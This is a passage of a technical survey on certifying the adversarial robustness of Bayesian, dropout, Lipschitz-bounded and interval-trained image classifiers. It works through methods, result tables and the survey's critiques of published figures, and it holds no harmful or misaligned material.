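Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee by changing how a classifier makes predictions. A developer who already has a probabilistic model, such as a Bayesian neural network, may instead want a guarantee for the model as it stands. This is difficult because an attacker chooses the input while the weights are random, so a proof has to take the worst case over inputs and the average over weights. The output distribution is usually the softmax output averaged over the posterior distribution of the weights.

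### A general form for probabilistic requirements

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, put many requirements of this kind into one form. A network φ turns a distribution over inputs, p₀, into a distribution over outputs, φ(p₀). The requirement is

ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in P₀,

where P₀ is the set of allowed input distributions and ψ is a function that assigns a number to each output distribution.

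For an ordinary attack, each p₀ puts all of its probability on one image within ε of the original. If i is the true label, robust classification requires that

E[softmaxⱼ − softmaxᵢ] ≤ 0 for every other label j,

where E averages over the random weights. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would require the classifier to be wrong.)

The average has to be over probabilities, not raw scores, as it is when the network makes predictions. Suppose the score for "cat" is 10 higher than the score for "dog" in one network and 2 lower in two others. The average score for "cat" is then 2 higher, but the probabilities of "cat" are about 1, 0.12 and 0.12. Their average is 0.41, so the prediction is "dog".

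The stability constraint fits the same form. Total variation is the largest gain in probability that any group of labels receives. Limiting it to τ therefore means that, for every group A,

E[probability of A] − p(A|x) − τ ≤ 0,

where p(A|x) is the group's probability on the clean image. With ten labels there are 1,022 groups to check. Berrada and colleagues don't test this requirement, but they do test one about unfamiliar images, such as a letter shown to a network that knows only digits. There, the average probability of every label must stay below a threshold, so that the network remains unsure whatever the attacker does.

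### Functional multipliers

As a small example of how the proof works, let h = w·x, where an attacker chooses x between 0 and 1, and w is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The task is to bound the average of h². For a given x, this average is 2x², so its maximum is 2. In a deep network, nobody can do this calculation directly, because the randomness passes through many layers. A crude alternative is to ignore the probabilities and use the largest possible value of h, which is 2. This gives a bound of 4, because it treats w = 2 as certain.

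A functional multiplier is a function λ(h) that we subtract and then add back:

E[h²] = E[h² − λ(h)] + E[λ(h)].

This equation is true for any λ. The first average can't exceed the largest value of h² − λ(h) for h between 0 and 2. The second can't exceed its largest value over the attacker's choices of x. Hence

E[h²] ≤ max over h of [h² − λ(h)] + max over x of E[λ(h)].

Every choice of λ therefore gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a loose one. With λ(h) = 2h, the first maximum is 0. Since w is 1 on average, the second is the maximum of 2x, which is 2. The bound is then 2, which is the true maximum. Choosing λ(h) = h or λ(h) = 3h gives a bound of 3, and choosing λ(h) = 0 gives the crude bound of 4 again.

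The method takes its name from the Lagrange multiplier, which is normally one number per constraint. Here, h must have the distribution that the input and the weights produce. This imposes a separate constraint for every value of h, so the multiplier is a function of h.

A deeper network needs one multiplier for each layer. The bound then becomes a sum of smaller problems, each involving a single layer. Within each layer, the method averages over the random weights, which requires the randomness in different layers to be independent. Berrada and colleagues prove that when the requirement concerns an average, as in robust classification, some choice of multipliers gives the exact answer. But computing those multipliers is as hard as the original problem, so the experiments mostly use linear ones and improve them by gradient descent. This search can be approximate because any multipliers give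 a valid bound, as long as the final bound is computed exactly or overestimated.

For the last layer, the verification method finds the exact maximum over the softmax by trying every combination in which each label's score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten labels give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A hundred labels would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so this step wouldn't work for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

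### What the multipliers gained

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on Bayesian neural networks that other researchers had trained on MNIST without trying to make them easy to verify. The baseline pushes linear bounds on inputs and weights through the network. The table shows the share of the first 500 test images that each method certified, together with accuracy under attack:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | ε | Bound propagation | Functional multipliers | Under attack |
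|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

For the network with 512 neurons in one layer, true robustness is between 74.6% and 82.8%, a much narrower range than the baseline gives. Narrowing the range took about nine minutes per image on a graphics card, compared with 16 seconds for the baseline alone.

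The perturbations are small, and in the two-layer networks ε is only a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. Networks trained with the robust likelihood reached a similar certified robustness, about 75%, at ε = 0.1, four times the value used for the one-layer networks here. The results also depend on the bounds on each neuron, which come from another method. With simpler interval bounds, the multipliers certified only 57.0% of images for the 512-neuron network.

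For unfamiliar images, the measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC assumes that an attacker raises the confidence on each unfamiliar image to its proven upper limit. Berrada and colleagues used a Bayesian network and several dropout networks, which randomly switch off some neurons at each prediction:

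| Network | Unfamiliar images | ε | Guaranteed, bound propagation | Guaranteed, functional multipliers | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, MNIST | Letters | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, MNIST | Letters | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian, MNIST | Letters | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout (LeNet), MNIST | Letters | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Dropout (VGG-64), CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

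The rise from 0% to 29.5% is a technical advance, since the older method proved nothing about that network, but 29.5% isn't yet a useful guarantee. A detector that ignored the image and gave a random confidence would have an AUC of 50%, and no attack could lower it. Only the Bayesian network at the two smaller perturbation sizes has a guarantee above 50%.

The figures measured under attack are also too high. The Bayesian network's true AUC under attack can't rise with ε, because a larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, but the measured AUC rises from 86.9% to 88.8%. The attack apparently missed some damaging perturbations at the larger sizes.

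A third experiment replaced the attacker with random noise whose distribution is only partly known. The noise in each pixel is independent, averages zero and stays within ±0.04. A method that uses only the limits on the noise guaranteed an AUC of 5.4%, and linear multipliers, which also use its average, guaranteed 5.6%. Adding an exponential term, which can account for the way independent noise cancels, raised this to 23.2%. The calculation also used a limit of 0.1 on the noise's spread, but it could have used 0.04, because any noise that averages zero and stays within ±0.04 meets that tighter limit.

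### Weights without limits

The method requires each layer's output to stay within fixed limits, which a Gaussian posterior can't guarantee because its weights can take any value. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations from its mean. About 0.27% of a normal distribution lies beyond that cutoff, but the 512-neuron network has about 400,000 weights, so a typical draw from the original posterior would have about 1,100 weights beyond it. The proof covers only the truncated network, though the original's predictions are probably similar.

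*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) handles distributions with unbounded support differently. A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps an input to a distribution over short codes, draws a code and reconstructs the input from it. During training, the method finds a box of codes that holds at least, say, 95% of the probability under every allowed perturbation. It then bounds the reconstruction error for every code in the box, so the error stays within that bound at least 95% of the time, whichever perturbation the attacker picks. Such a box is easier to choose for codes than for weights, because a code normally has far fewer dimensions.

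### Robust networks and robust decisions

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties that a Bayesian neural network can have. The first is the posterior robustness probability:

P(f(x′, w) is safe for every allowed x′), with w drawn from the posterior.

The first property, probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior cannot be fooled by any allowed perturbation. (The term more often refers to robustness against random perturbations.) The second property, decision robustness, holds if the label with the highest probability after averaging over the posterior is safe for every allowed perturbation.

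A model can have the second property without having any of the first. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks, and the true label is "cat". Each network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, except under one perturbation, where it gives 0.3:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perturbation 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
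| Perturbation 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Any other | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An attacker can fool each of these networks individually, so the posterior probability of robustness is zero. The averaged decision is still always "cat", because a perturbation that fools one network does not affect the other two.

A model's decision can also change under attack when its posterior robustness probability is high. Suppose 98 of 100 networks give "cat" a probability of 0.505 everywhere, and an attack lowers it to 0.1 in the other two. The posterior robustness probability is 0.98, but the average probability of "cat" under attack is 0.497, so the decision changes if there are only two labels. The posterior robustness probability guarantees a robust decision only if every network in the posterior is robust.

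Berrada and colleagues argue for the second property because it matches how Bayesian networks are normally used. The first matters for a system that draws one network and keeps using it, as the Omega program does. It is the probability of a robustness event under the posterior, and conditioning on that event would require dividing by it. In the three-network example this probability is zero, so the posterior cannot be conditioned on robustness, although the averaged classifier is already robust.

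### Bounding both properties with boxes of weights

In a continuous posterior, any single network has probability zero, so proving that one sampled network is safe establishes nothing about the share of safe networks. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates this share from many samples, with a stated chance of error. Wicker and colleagues wanted bounds with no such chance, so they work with boxes of weights. The algorithm has four steps:

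1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Put an interval around each weight, which together define a box containing infinitely many networks.
3. Push the box of weights and the box of allowed images through the network together. A weight between −0.1 and 0.2 multiplied by an input between 1 and 3, for instance, gives a result between −0.3 and 0.6.
4. If every possible output is safe, count the whole box as safe and compute its posterior probability.

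If the boxes don't overlap, the total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the posterior robustness probability. One minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes, in which every network provably fails, is an upper bound. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.7 and the unsafe boxes 0.1, the true value lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

For decision robustness, the algorithm can use any box, even one that is neither wholly safe nor wholly unsafe. To get the lower bound, it multiplies the lowest probability of the true label in each box by the box's posterior probability and adds up the results, counting the label's probability as 0 in the part of the posterior that no box covers. Two boxes that hold 0.6 and 0.3 of the posterior, with lowest probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, give a lower bound of 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The upper bound uses the highest probabilities and counts the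 label's probability as 1 in the uncovered part. These bounds are meant to hold for the entire posterior, unlike the certificate from the work on robust likelihoods, which applies to a fixed set of sampled networks.

The same boxes can also change a posterior. Wicker and colleagues cite work on control systems by Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger that removes all the probability from weights outside a set proven safe. This is close to conditioning on a robustness event, but it uses a proof instead of an attack to determine which weights to keep.

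### Collision warnings, digits and traffic signs

In their largest case study, Wicker and colleagues analyzed a system that advises an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. The system consists of 40 Bayesian neural networks, each with 125 hidden neurons. They divided all possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and bounded the posterior robustness probability in each. The bounds showed that this probability was above 0.98 in 74.0% of the regions and below 0.05 in 20.6%. About 6% remained undecided.

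The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. The advice to turn sharply was the least reliable, with only 53.4% of "strong left" regions and 55.0% of "strong right" regions certified as safe. One suggested explanation is that the training data contained too few such cases. Bounding one region took about half a second, and the whole analysis took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

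The image experiments certified decisions. On MNIST, for a network with 128 hidden neurons trained with the robust likelihood, the lower bound on the true label's probability averaged above 0.5 up to ε = 0.075. Each image took about 25 seconds on one processor core. The largest model was a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that distinguished two German traffic signs. The method certified correct classification for 53.8% of 250 images when each pixel value could change by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale, taking about 34 seconds per image.

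That last figure is weak because a classifier that always chose the more common of the two signs would be correct, and provably stable, on at least half of the images. Robust training had also reduced accuracy to 72%. An ordinary Bayesian network reached 98%, but the method couldn't certify any images for it.

The five boxes that Wicker and colleagues report using for the collision system also can't hold 98% of the posterior. Each box extends 2.5 standard deviations from each sampled weight, and a normally distributed weight falls inside such an interval with a probability of at most 98.76%. The weights in this posterior are independent, and each collision network has more than 1,000 of them, so the probability of a whole box is less than 0.9876¹⁰⁰⁰, or about four in a million.

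The networks for digits and traffic signs have many more weights and boxes of similar width, so by the published formula their lower bounds should be practically zero. Either the boxes were much wider than the paper states, or their probability was not calculated with that formula. Until someone resolves this, the figures for Gaussian posteriors are uncertain. The objection doesn't apply to posteriors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because they consist of a finite list of networks. Each box can shrink to a single network, and the boxes together still cover the whole list.

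*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) expands boxes of safe weights step by step, using the network's gradient to decide where to search. The resulting bounds on the posterior robustness probability are up to 40% tighter than earlier ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Exact solvers for ordinary networks can't handle this task directly, because the weights are variables too, and multiplying them from layer to layer produces polynomials.

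### The worst quarter of outcomes

*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes, because an average over all outcomes can look safe even when a substantial share of them is bad. The paper scores each outcome by the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the true label. This score ranges from −1 for a fully confident right answer to 1 for a fully confident wrong one.

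They sampled perturbed images and network weights together. All the figures below are accurate to within 0.1, with high probability:

| Fashion-MNIST | All outcomes | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise up to 0.1 | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Rotation up to 15° | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Change of contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

In the worst quarter of outcomes, the network is wrong with high confidence. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss this and conclude that the network handles all three kinds of change. A similar network for MNIST scored −0.986 or lower even in its worst quarter.

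Estimating the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes takes more samples as α shrinks. On MNIST, estimating the overall average to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 2,520 samples, while estimating the average over the worst quarter (α = 0.25) takes 38,844. Halving α roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

Zhang and colleagues call these perturbations attacks, but their method draws them at random, so its guarantee doesn't cover a perturbation that someone has searched for. On MNIST, their bounds were 0.1 wide and took 4 seconds, while those from BNN-DP, a 2023 method, were 1.57 wide and took 25 seconds. However, BNN-DP has the harder task of bounding the averaged output for every input in a region, which complicates the comparison.

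The bad quarter may also come from a minority of the sampled networks, in which case averaging could still give the right label, as in the example with networks A, B and C. The risk measure is therefore better suited to finding hidden weaknesses than to certifying the averaged decision.

### Networks that feed a probabilistic circuit

Some probabilistic models have fixed weights but pass the network's output to a second stage that reasons about it. In a neural probabilistic circuit, a network first estimates attributes of an image, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, which computes exact probabilities by adding and multiplying, then turns the attributes into a distribution over classes:

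P(class|x) = Σ P(attributes|x) · P(class|attributes).

The sum runs over every combination of attributes. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, measure robustness by taking the largest total variation distance between the clean and perturbed class distributions, which is the left-hand side of the stability constraint, and averaging it over inputs.

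They prove that this change is at most the sum of the changes in the separate attributes, if the attributes are independent given the image. For example, if an attack can shift the distribution over colours by at most 0.05, shapes by 0.03 and symbols by 0.02, the class distribution moves by at most 0.10. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this attack cannot change the label, because that would take a shift of at least 0.4. By the data processing inequality, the circuit does not increase the bound, so a developer would need to verify only the network that recognises the attributes.

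Chen and Zhao also propose a more robust version, RNPC, which works like an error-correcting code. In one dataset, each image shows five digits, and the valid combinations for different classes differ in at least five places. If an attack changes one or two digits, the resulting combination is still closest to the right class, and RNPC assigns that combination's probability to that class. With one digit under attack and ε = 0.11, RNPC's accuracy was above 80%, while the original's was below 40%. Both exceeded 99% on clean images.

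These figures come from attacks, not proofs, and the attacks targeted the attributes instead of the final class. The datasets contained only attribute combinations that lie far apart, as RNPC requires. On traffic signs, RNPC did no better than the original, because an attack on one attribute disturbed the others too. Widening the groups until each covers every combination makes the output the same for every image, which is again perfectly stable but not useful. Accuracy was then 29.9% with or without an attack.

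The theoretical comparison between the two versions is less convincing than the experiments. It assumes that noise in the network satisfies differential privacy, so that an attack can change each attribute's probabilities by a factor of at most e^β. For K attributes, Chen and Zhao bound the change in RNPC's output by e^(Kβ) − 1. Their bound for the original version is this value multiplied by half the number of attribute combinations. With three digits and β = 0.1, the bounds are 0.35 and 175, although total variation can't exceed 1. A direct calculation gives the original version a bound of 1 − e^(−Kβ), or 0.26, which is lower than either, so the bounds don't establish that RNPC is more robust.

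Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, do supply proofs for systems of this general type. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The circuit computes the probability that the system obeys it:

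P(rule holds) = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front).

Exact bounds on this probability are hard to compute. The highest and lowest values occur when every network output is at one end of its range, so n outputs may require trying 2ⁿ combinations. Manginas and colleagues instead join the networks and the circuit into one computation and apply interval bound propagation to it.

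As usual, interval arithmetic loses the dependence between quantities. Suppose the probability of "brake" lies between 0.6 and 0.9, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, and "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest true probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. Interval arithmetic gives 0.603, because it combines the lowest value for "brake", 0.6, with the lowest for "accelerate", 0.1, although the two must add up to one.

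The method is still useful despite this loss, and it scales far better than exact solvers. Manginas and colleagues used it to verify a safety property on real driving images with two six-layer networks. They counted an image as robust if the probability that the rule holds stays above 0.5 for every allowed perturbation. A real vehicle would need a much stricter threshold, which the same bounds could check.

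## How the six approaches compare with certified robustness methods

Most research on certified robustness concerns only whether any allowed perturbation can change the top label of a single network with fixed weights. Besides randomised smoothing, there are three main ways to prove that none can. Developers can build the network so that its scores change slowly, train it so that its bounds are tight, or search case by case for a counterexample.

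### Networks whose scores cannot change quickly

If the raw scores F of a network have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length d moves the list of scores by at most L·d. The top label y at an input x is then safe for every perturbation shorter than

R = (F_y(x) − highest other score) / (√2·L).

The √2 is there because the worst perturbation moves two scores towards each other. If each moves by 0.1, the gap between the two scores shrinks by 0.2, but the list of scores moves by only 0.14. With L = 1, a "cat" score of 1.3 and a "dog" score of 0.8, the radius is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. The certificate takes no more computation than the prediction.

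A large gap does not guarantee robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known and small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The product can be much larger than L. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4 and the resulting radius is four times too small. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect vectors, without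 changing their length.

An early method, Parseval networks, adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, but training only brings W close to orthogonal, so the bound is inexact. Training a free matrix θ and setting W = exp(θ − θᵀ) makes W exactly orthogonal for any θ, but training has to compute this map at every step.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the optimiser, which removes the part of each gradient that would break orthogonality and multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a small matrix. Because A is small, I + A + ½A² is usually close enough to exp(A). Errors still build up, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

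Convolutions are harder to handle. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions, and instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Standard attention, the core of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

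Knowing the Lipschitz constant L is little use if the gaps between scores are tiny, so training must also widen them. The GloRo method adds a "not certified" label whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. The network then predicts an ordinary class only when that class's lead over the runner-up is large enough to certify the prediction at radius ε.

### Training against bounds

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against attacks with ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The network reached 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds.

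Certified training uses interval bounds in the loss, as the robust likelihood does in Bayesian training. It computes the usual cross-entropy from the lowest possible score of the true label and the highest possible score of each wrong label, which gives an upper bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation.

Loose bounds reduce accuracy because training has to shrink the interval boxes as well as the actual changes they enclose. For example, a layer that rotates two values by 45 degrees amplifies no perturbation in the ℓ2 norm, yet it makes an interval box √2 times as wide. Eight such rotations in a row return every input to where it started but make the box 16 times too wide. Training can narrow the box only by reducing harmless weights, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, pure interval training reached 67.5% accuracy on clean images and 56.0%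 certified accuracy.

Tighter bounds would seem the obvious remedy, but networks trained with them consistently do worse. One explanation that Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, which hampers gradient descent. Current methods keep the loose intervals and give them a small weight α:

(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval loss.

MTL-IBP, a method of this form, raised the two figures to 78.8% and 64.4%. Because the mixed loss is not an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier must check the network after training.

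Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the loss under attack with

KL(teacher's output on the clean image ‖ student's output on the attacked image),

where the teacher is a network of the same design that was trained against attacks. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps rewarding a wider gap between the scores without end. The teacher sets a finite target instead. If it gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, the ideal gap is ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.9. On Tiny ImageNet, lowering α steadily increased accuracy on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

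In a controlled comparison at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's internal features, certified 59.8%. CC-DIST reached 64.6% with a different teacher in its original paper, so the choice of method may account for little of the 5.4-point gap.

### Searching every case

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label or finds one that does. For ReLU networks, it relies on each neuron being either off (output zero) or on (output equal to its input). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and its exact worst case is easy to compute.

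The small network that interval bounds failed to certify at ε = 0.1 shows how the search works. Neuron 2 is on for every allowed input, but neuron 1 could be on or off, so the verifier splits the problem in two:

- With neuron 1 off, "cat" leads "dog" by 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.6, which is at least 0.2 over the allowed inputs.
- With neuron 1 on, the lead is 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.7, which is at least 0.3.

"Cat" leads in both cases, so the label is safe. In a larger network, one case might have remained unresolved, and the verifier would have split it again on another undecided neuron. The number of cases can double with every such neuron, so 30 neurons can produce about a billion cases. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these individually by computing bounds for a whole group of cases at once and dropping the group as soon as the bounds prove the label is safe.

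*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 such tools. α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bounds and the branching search on a graphics card, won. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108 problems solved. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written by prompting an AI, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

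These counts do not measure robustness, because the organisers and entrants choose hard problems. The vision-transformer problems, for example, leave out images on which an attack can fool the classifier and images that simple bounds can certify.

The same report has better evidence about scaling. One entrant trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 searches, 2,994 timed out, taking more than 800 hours in total. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with timeouts on 6.6% of images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with timeouts on 14.3%. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may well be more robust than the standard one.

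### The figures in 2026

Melis and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues give results in the ℓ∞ norm, and Hu and colleagues in the ℓ2 norm. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-tested robustness, supplies the comparison at ε = 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Network | Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
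| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| MTL-IBP, competition network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | – |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | – |
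| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | – | 73.7% |
| AD-CERT | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |

SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded design for the ℓ∞ norm, has the highest certified accuracy here at 8/255, at 40.4%. The leaderboard's best network scores 33 points above that under attack, and its accuracy on clean images is almost 39 points higher than SortNet's.

Little of that gap comes from loose proofs. AD-CERT's network gets 36.7% under AutoAttack and 35.8% with a proof, so the verifier left less than one point undecided. The demand for a proof doesn't explain most of the gap either. The teacher, with the same seven layers and no proofs, got only 42.0% under attack, although its clean accuracy was 20 points higher than the student's. The rest of the difference presumably comes from scale, since the leading network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is far larger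 and was trained on many more images. It is doubtful that certified training would gain as much from scale. The wider competition network certified slightly fewer images at 8/255 than the standard one, and about 1% of searches timed out for each.

The leaderboard's second-place network scored 75.3% under standard AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.1%.

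LipNeXt's progress comes mostly from size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the full dataset at the same radius, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, which is 8 points above the earlier best, but it has 2 billion parameters and the earlier network had 51 million. At radius 36/255, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, had already reached 40.7%.

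### Which figures can be ranked

Certified accuracies are directly comparable only for the same dataset, norm and radius, but a certificate at one radius also covers every smaller radius in the same norm. Randomised smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in 2019. Those certificates also hold at 36/255 (about 0.14), where LipNeXt certifies a smaller share of images. However, LipNeXt's certificate takes one pass through the network instead of the 100,000 that smoothing uses, and it has no sampling error.

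Converting a certificate from one norm to another usually weakens it too much for a useful comparison. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43. The largest LipNeXt radius in the CIFAR-10 tests, 108/255 or 0.42, is just too small to cover this. LipNeXt certified 55.8% of images at that radius, compared with 66.0% for the best network trained for ℓ∞ at 2/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, which is one eighteenth of 36/255. The table therefore doesn't show whether LipNeXt or AD-CERT is the better method. Hu and colleagues also don't report accuracy under attack, so readers can't tell from their figures how much robustness the certificates miss.

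### When a certificate is wrong

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic and correct code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the published code for GloRo met neither condition. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly affects the network's behaviour. The code then computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

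They also point out that power iteration, a common way to estimate how much a matrix stretches its input, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Their certifier uses exact fractions, and they proved its code correct with a program-verification tool. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its constant is valid depends on the numerical precision of the whole pipeline.

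### The six approaches and the three certificates side by side

In the table, "one pass" means running one network once.

| Method | What it limits | Inputs and perturbations | What it proves, and about which model | Cost in training; afterwards | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning the weights | Share of labels that an attack changes | People drawn at random; one attack each | Nothing; each sampled network has only passed a test | Many attacks per candidate; one pass | Two hidden neurons |
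| Robust likelihood | Worst-case probability of the true label | Training images; all in the ℓ∞ ball | Label given by an average of sampled networks, for one image at a time | Interval bounds at each step; one pass per sampled network | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
| Divergence penalty | Average of the worst changes in the softmax distribution | Training inputs; those the attack finds | Nothing | An attack at each step; one pass | 27-billion-parameter language model, with pairs of prompts |
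| Explicit limit | Average loss under attack, or loss under most random noise | Training images; attacks found or noise sampled | Average loss near the limit on new data, under strong assumptions | Up to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training; one pass | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
| Added noise | Distribution of votes | Every input; all in the ℓ2 ball | Label of the majority vote, with a small chance of error | Training with noise; 100 passes to predict, 100,000 to certify | ImageNet |
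| Verifying a probabilistic model | Averaged probabilities, or share of unsafe networks | Chosen inputs; usually all in the ℓ∞ ball | Averaged decision, or bounds on the share of safe networks | None; seconds to minutes per image to certify | Dropout network, CIFAR-10 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Change in all scores | Every input; all in a norm ball | Label of the network itself | Orthogonal updates; one pass, certificate included | 2 billion parameters, ImageNet |
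| Certified training | Mix of loss under attack and interval loss | Training images; the interval part covers the ℓ∞ ball | Nothing until a verifier has checked the network | Attack and interval bounds at each step; one pass | Seven-layer network, Tiny ImageNet |
| Complete verification | Nothing; it checks the label | Chosen inputs; all in the perturbation set | Label of the network itself, or a counterexample | None; up to 1,000 seconds per image, with some timeouts | 138-million-parameter ImageNet network, among the 2026 competition's problems |

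Unlike the other approaches, conditioning returns many candidate networks. The developer can choose among them but gets no proof about any one of them. A complete verifier could supply those proofs. The income classifier in the Omega experiment has only two hidden neurons, so if they are ReLUs, the verifier would need to check only four cases to determine whether any perturbation can change the label for a given person. Checking all ten sampled networks on 1,000 people each would then take at most 40,000 small calculations. The results would cover only those people.

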